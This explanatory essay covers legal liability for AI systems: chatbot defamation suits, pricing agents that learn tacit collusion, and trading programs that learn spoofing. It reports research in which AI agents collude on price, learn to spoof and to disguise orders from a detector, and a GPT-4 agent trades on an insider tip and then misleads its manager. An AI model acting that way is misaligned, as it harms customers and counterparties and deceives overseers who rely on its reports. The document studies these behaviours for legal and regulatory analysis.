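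Starbuck sued Google that October over 22 statements its AI tools had generated about him since mid-August, including accusations of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the leg. Google replied that Starbuck had deliberately misused the tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

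In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Delaware's rules helped Starbuck because at this stage he only had to show that success was possible, while federal courts require a claim to be plausible. Google had also agreed to assume, for its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

Some of Starbuck's evidence was the chatbot's own output, which allegedly said that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust software that he accused of lying constantly. Adams answered that she could not assume these statements were false before the parties had exchanged evidence. At trial, they would probably carry little weight without Google's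 usage records and design documents, because a language model can generate false statements about itself as easily as about a person.

Adams also counted the AI's invented sources in Starbuck's favour. Courts treat fabrication as evidence of actual malice because a reporter who makes up a source knows it does not exist. But when a model makes one up, that is not evidence of what anyone at Google knew.

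Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that Cason had ruled after seeing the evidence, including the warnings. Walters had also survived a motion to dismiss, as Haynes Boone notes, but later lost. Starbuck's best argument for a different result is that he complained to Google before the AI produced the 22 statements.

### Does a complaint give the company knowledge?

Starbuck first complained in December 2023, in a public post about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but two months later she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter.

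A company that learns its chatbot has made a particular false statement and lets the chatbot repeat it is like a newspaper that reprints a story after learning it is wrong. At least one employee then knows about a specific mistake, as was the case after Moffatt complained to Air Canada. Adams noted that courts have also accepted a refusal to retract a false statement as evidence of actual malice.

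The company can reply that knowing about some errors doesn't mean it knew about the one in question. Adams had not seen Starbuck's letters. If they mentioned only the riot, Google would not have learned from them that its AI would later accuse Starbuck of a shooting. The riot claim would then be his strongest, since it appears four times among the 22 statements.

This reply weakens as complaints about the same person accumulate. A company with good evidence that its chatbot regularly invents crimes when asked about Starbuck has strong reason to doubt the next accusation, even if the details are new. That looks very much like the awareness of probable falsity that actual malice requires, although it is hard to reconcile with Cason's focus on the specific output.

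The knowledge also has to belong to the people responsible for the publication. In *Sullivan*, the *New York Times* had articles in its files that contradicted an advertisement it printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove that the people responsible for the advertisement had acted with actual malice. Google made a similar argument about letters sent to its lawyers. Adams was not convinced that the legal department played no part in policing the AI's output, and left the question for later.

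Even if a complaint reaches the right person at the company, that person may not believe it. Guilty people also deny accusations, and if a denial were enough to prove that a company knew a statement was false, anyone could suppress true statements by writing a letter. This objection has less force when the company could check the facts in a few minutes, such as when the AI cites an article that does not exist.

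The final question is what the company could have done. OpenAI's expert in *Walters* said it was nearly impossible to prevent every error. It should be easier to stop a chatbot from answering questions about one person's criminal record, though a crude filter would also block true answers and answers about other people with the same name. Google complained that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams did not require him to explain that at this stage.

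### Claims without fault in Germany and England

Under German defamation law, a victim can usually get an order to stop without proving fault, as under the consumer law in the Aesthetify case.

On August 6, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user on the social network X that Campact, a German campaigning association, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money. In September, the Hamburg regional court temporarily banned xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025).

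The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on Grok's account. It saw no reason to think users would discount a statement because an AI had written it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so the court expected readers to find them especially credible. Cason reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT, but she was considering one sceptical user who had received specific warnings, while Grok had posted its answer publicly and cited sources.

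The Hamburg order has limited value as a precedent. The court issued it as an interim decision without an oral hearing, and xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true. The order also concerns a particular post, so if Grok made the same claim in other words, Campact and xAI might dispute whether the ban covered it.

In May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), issued a similar order against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Among other things, the order barred Google from claiming that a company ran scams. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges disagreed because the overview made sense on its own and contained no sign that it was unreliable, Richard Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal.

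The companies in the Munich case had also complained to Google. They sent a formal legal warning, but a search on February 10, 2026 still produced much the same answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first*. The companies did not need to prove Google's knowledge to get the order in Germany, but in the United States they would have used this sequence to prove it.

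English law does not require fault for a basic defamation claim either, even one for damages, but the statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Walters would probably have lost in England too, because the only person who read the accusation quickly found out that it was false. Tedone asks whether an English court would reach Cason's result for the same reasons. It probably would not, because OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors would matter much less than the lack of harm. Wolf River would have a much stronger claim in England because of its cancelled contracts.

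## What if pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being told to?

In the United States, high prices that separate programs reach by themselves are probably lawful. If each firm runs its own program, shares no data and has no understanding with its rivals, there is no agreement to prosecute, even if customers pay what a cartel would have charged. European law has much the same gap. Researchers have produced such prices many times in simulated markets, but the effect often shrinks when the sellers' programs differ, and how common it is in real markets is unclear.

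### Why rivals can keep prices high without agreeing

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If they compete hard, each makes $6,000 a week. If both charge the monopoly price, which is the price a single owner of both stations would choose, each makes $10,000. A station that undercuts while the other still charges the monopoly price makes $16,000 that week, because it takes most of the customers. If the stations competed for only one week, both would undercut.

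But they compete every week. If one station answers a price cut by going back to the competitive price for good, the other gains $6,000 in the week of the cut and loses $4,000 in every week after it. Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar earned next week. High prices can last if both stations have a discount factor of at least:

(profit from undercutting − profit at the high price) ÷ (profit from undercutting − competitive profit)

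Here that is (16 − 10) ÷ (16 − 6), or 0.6. A station that values next week's dollar at more than 60 cents does better by leaving its price alone. Most businesses value it at nearly a full dollar, so the condition is easy to meet. Neither owner has to say anything, as long as each expects the other to respond to a price cut.

Researchers measure how close sellers come to the monopoly outcome with an index called the profit gain:

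(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the stations average $9,000 a week, their profit gain is (9 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6), or 0.75. Zero means full competition and one means monopoly. The index doesn't measure how much customers overpay, which could be very little if the monopoly price is close to the competitive one. It also doesn't show why profits are high. A program that had failed to discover that a lower price earns more could get the same score, so researchers also look at what happens after a price cut.

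### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. Two learning programs set prices in a simulated market where a unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program could choose from 15 prices and kept a table with a score for every price in every situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so there were 225 situations and 3,375 scores.

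After each round, a program updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and the discount factor, δ, was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest score. The rule doesn't refer to the rival's profit or to cooperation.

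The programs reached profit gains of 70% to 90%. To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then returned to roughly their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. When the starting price was $1.78, for example, the other program cut its price by about 13%. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Economists call this pattern of prices a punishment, without implying a motive.

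The best evidence that punishment mattered is that profits fell almost to the competitive level when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which left them unable to punish each other. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that later profits counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16%. Adding competitors had a smaller effect, with a profit gain of 64% for three sellers and 56% for four.

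The obvious weakness is that the programs learned slowly. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But a simulated rival may behave differently from the real one, and for some years it was reasonable to doubt that this kind of collusion would occur outside the laboratory.

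### Language models as pricing agents

Language models weaken that objection because they come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in nearly the same simulated market. They last updated the paper in August 2026, and they mention that several airlines, including Delta, have begun to use generative AI in pricing.

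Two copies of the model, one for each firm, set prices for 300 rounds. Before each decision, a copy received its firm's costs, sales and profits, both firms' prices for up to 100 past rounds, and its own notes from the previous round. It did not receive the demand formula, could not send messages, and had no information that its rival was a program.

The instructions, or prompt, made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion. The researchers compared two endings, one of which, in the "profit" prompt, said that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, in the "undercutting" prompt, encouraged riskier experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

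Over 21 runs with each prompt, both prompts led to prices above the competitive price. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of about $1.69. The profit prompt led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to a monopolist's. The undercutting prompt did not give the model new information, because copies with the profit prompt also answered, 20 times out of 20, that a lower price would sell more. The wording seems to have changed which considerations the model acted on. A shopkeeper could easily write either sentence without thinking about competitors.

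When Fish and colleagues added a statement to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price barely moved, although in theory impatience should make price cuts more attractive. References to price wars also appeared more often in the model's notes than before.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was $1.79. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit gain was (27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43. In this test, the more capable model still earned well above the competitive level, but far less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

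The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than in the Q-learning experiment. When a rival charged 10 cents less in one round, agents given the profit prompt charged about one cent less in the next, and agents given the undercutting prompt charged about a fifth of a cent less. This is consistent with rewards and punishments, as Fish and colleagues say, but ordinary competitors also lower their prices when a rival does. Their tests of the agents' written plans add some support for the punishment explanation, though whether such plans could count as evidence of intent is a separate question.

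### How easily the effect breaks down

Most of these experiments pair a program with a copy of itself, while real competitors often use different software, goals and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the sellers differ. They mainly used an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They told "patient" agents to value future profits highly and "short-sighted" agents to consider only the current round.

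| Sellers | DeepSeek model: price compared with competitive level | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% above | 57% above |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% above | 36% above |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% above | 42% above |
| Both short-sighted | About equal | 29% below |
| Patient large model and patient smaller model | 21% above | Not tested |
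| Patient language model and Q-learning program | 2–8% above | Not tested |

Differences in patience or data removed more than half of the overcharge with the DeepSeek model, but only about a quarter to a third with GPT-5-mini, where customers still paid at least 36% too much. "Fragile" therefore describes the DeepSeek result much better than the GPT-5-mini result. The differences were also extreme, since few firms would tell a pricing program to ignore everything after today, and an online shop can hardly stop its competitors from seeing its prices.

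Keppo and colleagues also tested five DeepSeek agents, which charged about 15% above the competitive price. They report that collusion faded as they added sellers and put the figure at only 3%, but they measured it against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding sellers lowers the competitive price, and their own demand formula gives about $1.31 for five. Prices did become unstable with five sellers, as theory predicts, but they stayed above the competitive level.

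Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran Fish and colleagues' two prompts with another DeepSeek model. The profit prompt again produced higher prices, but the undercutting prompt led to prices slightly below the competitive level on average. The prompt's wording therefore still affected prices, but the finding that both prompts raise them did not replicate.

Evidence from real markets is scarce. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which Keppo and colleagues discuss, found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This fits the theory, since a station cannot keep prices high alone. But the result could also arise if the stations had bought the same product from one vendor, in which case the earlier questions about shared software would apply.

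### Ways to bring prices down

The simplest remedy is to tell the program not to collude, but studies disagree on whether this works. In the tests by Keppo and colleagues, this instruction led two patient GPT-5-mini agents to charge about $1.04 for a product that cost $1 to make. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a written ban brought no reliable improvement. Its agents chose how much of several products to make instead of setting prices, and colluded by dividing the products between them. Differences in the market, models and wording could all explain the conflicting results, so a regulator could not count on an instruction working in a new setting. A firm would also have little reason to keep an instruction that removed nearly all its profit.

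Penalties worked more consistently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a monitoring program that checked public market results for signs of coordination and imposed sanctions from a published list. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Garra deducted expected damages from the agents' profits whenever prices stayed above the competitive level, without telling the agents why. On a version of the index based on prices instead of profits, the deductions lowered the score for the profit prompt from 0.57 to 0.08, while a written warning that somebody was monitoring the market lowered it to 0.24. Adding a third seller that charged random prices near the old competitive level worked even better, pushing prices below the new competitive level.

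Garra ran each test only seven times, so the exact figures are uncertain. The larger problem is that the simulated regulator could calculate the competitive price from the demand formula. In a real cartel case, economists for each side can argue for years about what customers would have paid under competition.

### High prices without any threat

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that pricing programs can fail to compete even when they are good at making money and cannot threaten each other. Many economists would expect such programs to compete, because they regard punishment as what separates collusion from high prices that result from a mistake.

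Suppose Anna and Ben sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Customers will pay up to $10 and always buy from the cheaper shop. Anna installs a program that learns which price earns the most. Ben then installs one that ignores what Anna does and picks either $10 or $4 at random each day, with equal odds.

If Anna's program charges $9.99, it sells on the days Ben charges $10 and earns about $5 a day on average. If it charges $3.99, it sells every day but earns only $3.99, so it settles on $9.99. Customers pay Anna $9.99 on half the days and Ben $4 on the others, or about $7 on average, although competition should have driven the price close to zero. Ben earns an average of $2 a day. If he charged $9.98 every day instead, Anna's program would soon learn to charge $9.97 and take all his customers.

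Neither program punishes price cuts. Ben's can't, because it doesn't use Anna's prices, and Anna's only searches for the most profitable price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a wide range of programs can produce high prices without punishment. The first seller's program must have "no regret", meaning that in the long run it earns about as much as the best single price would have. The second seller's program only has to earn as much as random pricing would. Both sellers share in the high profits, and for some pairs of programs, neither seller could gain by switching to another program.

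The proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but the researchers' calculations suggest that the true figure is at least 74%. The model is simple. It has two sellers, and customers buy the same total amount whatever the price. It also assumes that the first seller leaves its program in place while the second adapts to it. But if both sellers use certain common no-regret programs, prices in the simplest version of the model fall to the competitive level.

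Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs by forcing a price cut and watching for retaliation. An investigator who tested Anna's and Ben's programs this way would find no retaliation and might clear both. A ban on threats could therefore leave customers paying high prices even if sellers fully complied with it.

### Why American law allows tacit collusion

Parallel conduct alone is not an agreement under *Theatre Enterprises*, and in *Brooke Group* (1993) the U.S. Supreme Court described tacit collusion as not in itself unlawful. The main justification comes from Donald Turner, a law professor who argued in 1962 that a firm with few competitors cannot sensibly set a price without considering how they will respond. To ban this, a court would have to either order managers to ignore what they know about their competitors or take over the firm's pricing decisions itself.

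Richard Posner, another law professor, disagreed in 1969. He thought a seller who keeps its price high, expecting others to do the same, is in effect accepting an offer, and that courts could treat this as an agreement. Courts mostly sided with Turner. Posner later became a judge, and in a 2015 case about the price of text messages he accepted that firms may raise their prices hoping competitors will follow, as long as they do not communicate about it.

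Turner's argument is weaker for software. A manager can't forget that the station across the road will react, but an engineer can remove rival prices from a program's inputs or stop it from answering a price cut with a deeper one. A court could order changes like these without setting a price. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not make two separate programs an agreement under current law.

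### How far European law reaches

The European Union's ban on concerted practices may not cover pricing programs that learn to coordinate without any contact between firms. The ban covers direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor or reveals a firm's plans. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the EU's Court of Justice said that every firm must decide its market policy independently, but may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do. British competition law uses the same concept of concerted practices.

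In *Wood Pulp* (1993), pulp producers had announced their prices to customers before each quarter, and the prices were often the same. The court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. It also held that the announcements were not themselves a violation, because they did not make any producer more certain of what the others would do. Two learning programs that observe each other's published prices have even less contact than the pulp producers had, and an obvious alternative explanation for their prices is that each program was separately maximising profit.

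The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a firm cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming an algorithm, which remains under its control. This establishes who is responsible for a concerted practice, but someone still has to prove that one occurred.

EU law also forbids firms to abuse a dominant position they hold together, and firms that coordinate tacitly can sometimes hold such a position. But the high prices alone would have to count as the abuse, and authorities rarely bring cases over excessive prices because it is hard to determine what a fair price would have been.

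### If a firm notices and does nothing

Suppose a manager sees that whenever her program cuts a price, her rival's program cuts further, and both then return to a high price. She understands this effect and leaves her program running. Knowing how a rival will react still does not amount to an agreement with that rival.

The earlier cases on shared software do little to change this. The travel agencies in *Eturas* had received a message they could have objected to, and the Atlantic City hotels had allegedly given private data to a common vendor. The manager has received only public prices from her rival, and it is hard to say what she should do about them. She could tell her program to charge less, but she cannot work out from the law how much less.

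Her position would change if she told investors that her software would keep prices up as long as others' did. A court might see that as an invitation, and a rival's response could look like acceptance. Winston & Strawn, a law firm whose advice Fish and colleagues quote, warns clients not to disclose information about their pricing algorithms because regulators could treat the disclosure as a form of communication. The programs might also communicate without her. In a 2026 experiment that Fish and colleagues mention, the company Andon Labs let language models contact one another, and the models used that contact to collude. Messages between programs would be much better evidence of an agreement than matching prices, but a court would still have to decide whether the messages bound the firms.

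The US Justice Department expects companies to know what their software does. According to Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior official in criminal competition enforcement, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning matters because prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide how to treat it. But poor compliance is not a crime if there was no agreement. An honest firm may not be able to find out whether its software will collude by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether its pricing advice would lead to collusion, ChatGPT answered no.

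### Proposals that do not require an agreement

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), by the University of Pennsylvania economist Joseph Harrington, makes the best-known proposal, which is to ban pricing programs with certain properties even without any agreement. Courts look for communication between human managers partly because they cannot observe a manager's strategy, such as a plan to punish price cuts. But an investigator can examine a program's strategy by reading its code or by feeding it invented prices and recording its responses.

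Harrington proposed a way for researchers to identify which properties to ban. They would run learning programs in simulated markets, compare the ones that end up with high prices to the ones that end up with competitive prices, and look for properties found only in the first group. They would then test whether banning those properties lowers prices without making the programs worse at legitimate tasks, such as responding to changes in demand.

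The experiments since then support part of this plan. Calvano and colleagues could identify punishment by testing the programs, but the detailed strategies varied too much between sessions for a typical one to emerge. Investigators would therefore probably learn more from testing a program than from reading its code. Language models are harder to test, since a small change in the prompt can change their behaviour, and a firm could pass with one prompt and then use another. A ban would also have to distinguish punishment from ordinary price matching, which usually benefits customers. The most serious objection is that programs can keep prices high without the property that the ban would most likely target, as Anna's and Ben's do.

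Other researchers would audit prices, so the auditor wouldn't need to know anybody's intentions or read any code. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) and Chassang and Ortner (2023), whose proposals Arunachaleswaran and colleagues discuss, suggest a stricter version of the no-regret test. For each price a seller charged, the auditor asks whether the seller would have earned more by charging some other price on those same days if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. If both sellers in a market pass, the average price must approach the competitive level.

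But both sellers have to pass. Anna would pass, because no other price would have earned her more. Ben would fail, because on the days he charged $4 he could have charged $9.98 and still made the sale. That is the right result for customers, but Ben would be in trouble for charging too *little* on those days, which would be hard to explain to a judge. A small shop with a badly designed program could fail the same way without affecting the market. The auditor would also need good estimates of costs and demand.

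The audit assumes that rivals do not react, so a seller can pass only by pricing as if they did not. That requirement is close to the order that Turner thought no court could give a human manager. An engineer could build a program that follows it, but a firm that used such a program alone might lose money to its competitors, so the rule would have to apply to everyone in the market.

Regulators could also use an existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" even when there is no agreement. The Federal Trade Commission tried to use it against parallel pricing in the *Ethyl* case. Four makers of petrol additives had given customers advance notice of price increases and promised them the lowest price offered to anyone, which made it easier for each company to follow the others' prices. In 1984 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the Commission's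 order. It held that, without an agreement, the Commission needed at least some evidence that the companies had an anticompetitive intent or purpose, or that they had no independent, legitimate business reason for their conduct.

A firm with a learning program could satisfy that test easily, because it bought the program to set prices efficiently and nobody there planned to weaken competition. The Commission would have a better case against a manager who had tested several prompts and kept the one that stopped price wars, particularly if she had written down why. She could still answer that she chose the most profitable prompt, as businesses normally do.

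Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if it finds that some feature harms competition, even if no firm has broken the law. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. Either authority could, for example, limit how often programs may change prices. But these investigations are slow and normally lead to changes in future conduct, so customers who have already overpaid would get nothing back.

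## What if a trading program learns to manipulate a market by itself?

In the United States, a firm whose trading program taught itself to spoof would probably have a good defence to a spoofing charge. It might still be liable for fraud if it ignored clear warnings, or for poor supervision if its controls were weak. European and British regulators could act against the misleading orders without proving intent, but a criminal conviction there would also require it. Researchers have seen programs learn several kinds of manipulation in simulated markets. Few studies observe trading agents together in a live market, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), so it is unclear how often programs learn to manipulate real markets.

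### How a program discovers that misleading orders pay

A program can learn to spoof without anyone describing a spoof to it. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built a simulated stock market with 1,010 simple traders. Ten were fast traders that predicted the next price from the balance of buy and sell orders, so a misleading order could distort their predictions. Byrd added a Q-learning program like those in the pricing experiments. It could buy shares, sell them, place a large bid just below the current price, refresh that bid, cancel its orders or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

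Suppose the program happens to buy some shares and then place a large bid. The fast traders see more demand and push the price up. If the program then sells, it earns more than usual, so bidding while it holds shares gets a higher score and the program does it more often. If somebody sells to it at the bid, it can lose heavily, so cancelling the bid in time also scores well. Eventually the program buys, bids, sells and cancels in the same order as a human spoofer.

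Byrd compared several versions, using a detector that had learned to recognise a hand-written spoofing program.

| Program | Average daily profit | Detector score (0 to 1) | Average result for the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rules written by hand | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learning, but unable to place bids below the market or cancel | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Spoofing rules written by hand | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
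| Learning, with every action available | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learning, with the detector steering it away from spoofing | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Byrd made the profitable sequence fairly easy to find by giving the program only six possible actions. But any market-making program needs to place and cancel bids, so a firm could not remove those actions without giving up market making.

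The steered program had a low detector score, but it may still have misled the fast traders in a way the detector did not recognise. It earned about 40 times as much as the honest program, and the fast traders lost about 50 times as much to it. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises. A firm that relied on such a detector could therefore have a clean compliance record while its program continued to manipulate the market.

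*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another experiment, in which a model learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as legitimate market making. Byrd explains that the researchers trained the model against a detector, so evading detection was part of its task. The experiment is better evidence of what a determined manipulator could build than of what a program might learn by accident.

A program's risk limit can also affect how often it spoofs. A market maker earns money by continually offering to buy and sell, but risks holding shares that fall in value. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a learning program spoofs more often when the market maker is more willing to bear that risk. This makes sense because the main danger of a fake order is that somebody accepts it. A manager could raise the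 limit for ordinary commercial reasons and make spoofing more likely without realising it.

### Real orders that move a benchmark

A program can also manipulate a market with orders that actually trade. Many financial contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published figure that may be calculated from recent trades. Suppose a fund holds a contract that pays $1 million for every cent the benchmark rises. If its program loses $200,000 by overpaying for shares, and those trades raise the benchmark by a cent, the fund makes $800,000 overall.

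An early draft by Barr and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning, Algorithms, and Manipulation Law* (2021), connected this kind of simulation to the law of manipulation. A technical paper, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, describes a similar market in which one trader holds outside contracts tied to the benchmark and many others do not. The researchers tested both simple manipulative strategies and ones that a program developed through deep reinforcement learning, a more powerful form of trial and error. Manipulation increased the traders' combined gains when the outside contracts were included, but reduced their gains from trading in the market itself. People on the other side of the outside contracts are the most likely to lose, and they may never trade in that market.

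The US ban on spoofing does not cover this conduct, because the orders are not placed with a plan to cancel them. Traditional price manipulation is a closer fit, but it requires a specific intent to create an artificial price. The best evidence of that intent might be how the program is rewarded. If an engineer scores the program only on its own trades, overpaying does not raise its score. If the score also includes the fund's profit on its benchmark contracts, overpaying can raise it, and a court can examine the engineer's decision to include them. However, the engineer may only have wanted to measure the fund's total profit.

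### Programs that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also learn something close to the tacit collusion seen in pricing experiments. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares either of them buys raises the price they both pay by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, leaving a profit of $4 a share, or $16,000 each. If each buys 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But if one trader buys 3,000, the other can make $20,250 by buying 4,500, which leaves the first with $13,500.

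Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning programs in this position. The programs knew what each asset was worth and traded against investors who placed random orders, while a market maker set the price. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. This made prices less accurate, as in the example, where the price moves only halfway to the share's true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

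In calm markets with few random orders, the programs restrained one another by reacting to the price. When it moved much more than usual, they traded aggressively for a round or two and then held back again. With two programs, the profit gain, measured as in the pricing experiments, was about 0.75. It fell to zero when the researchers stopped giving the programs the previous price, which is good evidence that the threat of aggressive trading mattered. Profits were only about 10% above the competitive level.

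In noisy markets, the programs placed small orders because they underrated large ones. A program that places a large order just as other investors happen to buy may lose a lot of money. It then gives large orders a low score and rarely tries them again, so it never discovers that the loss was bad luck. If a large order happens to do well, it gets a high score, and the program repeats it until the score becomes accurate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and all the programs drift towards small orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a market can work efficiently despite naive traders only if their mistakes are independent. Programs that learn in the same way may all make the same mistake.

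Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether trading programs punish each other. They copied a running market, forced one program to trade more aggressively in the copy, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Q-learning programs moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but the rival did not react, and the more aggressive program made more money. Programs set to maximise only the current round's profit held back even more, although the threat of later punishment could not influence them. Tran and Yu concluded that the learning bias caused the restraint.

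This does not really contradict Dou and colleagues, who found that punishment requires a large group of investors who trade on price alone and ignore news about an asset's value. The basic market in Tran and Yu's study has no such investors, so the bias is what Dou and colleagues would expect there. When Tran and Yu reduced the random orders, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

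Learning programs do not always end up sharing high profits. In a simulation of competing market makers in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), an adaptive program captured a dominant share of the trading.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues say their programs had no agreement, communication or intent. Brown is right about US competition law, but Dou and colleagues use the word for an outcome in which the programs earn more by holding back. They also argue that both kinds of restraint affect other investors in much the same way, and those effects matter more to a regulator than what economists call the restraint.

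### Language models that trade

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported an early example of misconduct by a language model in a simulated trading job. They told GPT-4 that its firm was doing badly and then gave it an inside tip about a merger. The model often traded on the tip, although it had information that management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported to its manager, it left out the tip and gave another reason for the trade. The researchers had not instructed it to break the rules or mislead the manager, but they had designed the situation to put it under pressure.

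Newer experiments with language models have had mixed results. In Tran and Yu's simulated market, GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as expected under competition. A much smaller model that had learned by playing against copies of itself earned as much as a cartel, but only because it had learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value in its prompt, which it also did when it had no rival. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an auction experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Pressure from an authority figure also increased collusion, while regulatory oversight reduced it.

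The Apollo experiment suggests that a firm can't reliably catch misconduct by reading the explanations a model gives its manager. The model's private notes may not be reliable either. Tran and Yu found that most models that wrote about price wars never started one. The survey also describes a model that reported its reasoning more faithfully than the others and still kept prices above the competitive level.

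### When ignoring a warning becomes recklessness

American law is hard to apply to Byrd's program because nobody had the state of mind that spoofing requires. Michael Coscia asked for software that cancelled its large orders, but the engineer here asked only for profit. Recklessness is not enough for spoofing, so Byrd thinks a learning program that spoofs inadvertently may not break the ban. Recklessness is enough for fraud under CFTC Rule 180.1, but someone at the firm must still have ignored a serious and obvious danger.

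Suppose a firm's surveillance software flags the program on Monday for cancelling several large bids. If the compliance manager receives hundreds of alerts a week and misses this one, she is probably careless at most. By Friday the software has flagged the same pattern every day: the large bids disappear moments after the program sells. The exchange asks about the pattern, and she closes the inquiry without looking at the orders. A court could reasonably call that reckless. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), a securities fraud case, the federal appeals court in New York said defendants can be reckless if they ignore obvious signs of fraud or fail to check information they had a duty to monitor.

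If she looks at the orders, understands the pattern and leaves the program running, she is practically certain that it will cancel next week's large bids too. This certainty counts as knowledge rather than recklessness, so the firm would no longer be clearly safe from a spoofing claim. The firm could argue that she expected the program to cancel its orders but never intended to place a fake one herself. A regulator would have a stronger case if she had also increased the program's order size after learning how it made its money.

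### False signals in Europe and Britain

European law makes the civil case easier. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept in its own law after Brexit, bans orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It specifically mentions algorithmic trading and cancelled orders. The basic test concerns the signal, so a regulator could apply it to Byrd's program without showing that anyone planned the pattern.

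The English High Court used a similar test in *FCA v. Da Vinci Invest* (2015). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had sued a group of traders, and the companies they traded through, for placing and cancelling large share orders to move prices, much as Coscia did with futures. The court imposed injunctions and penalties of £7.57 million. Under the law in force at the time, the FCA had to show that the orders gave a false or misleading impression, but not that the traders intended to give one. That test would cover the same orders from a learning program, though the case does not show how a court would treat a program that found the strategy alone, because people had chosen it here.

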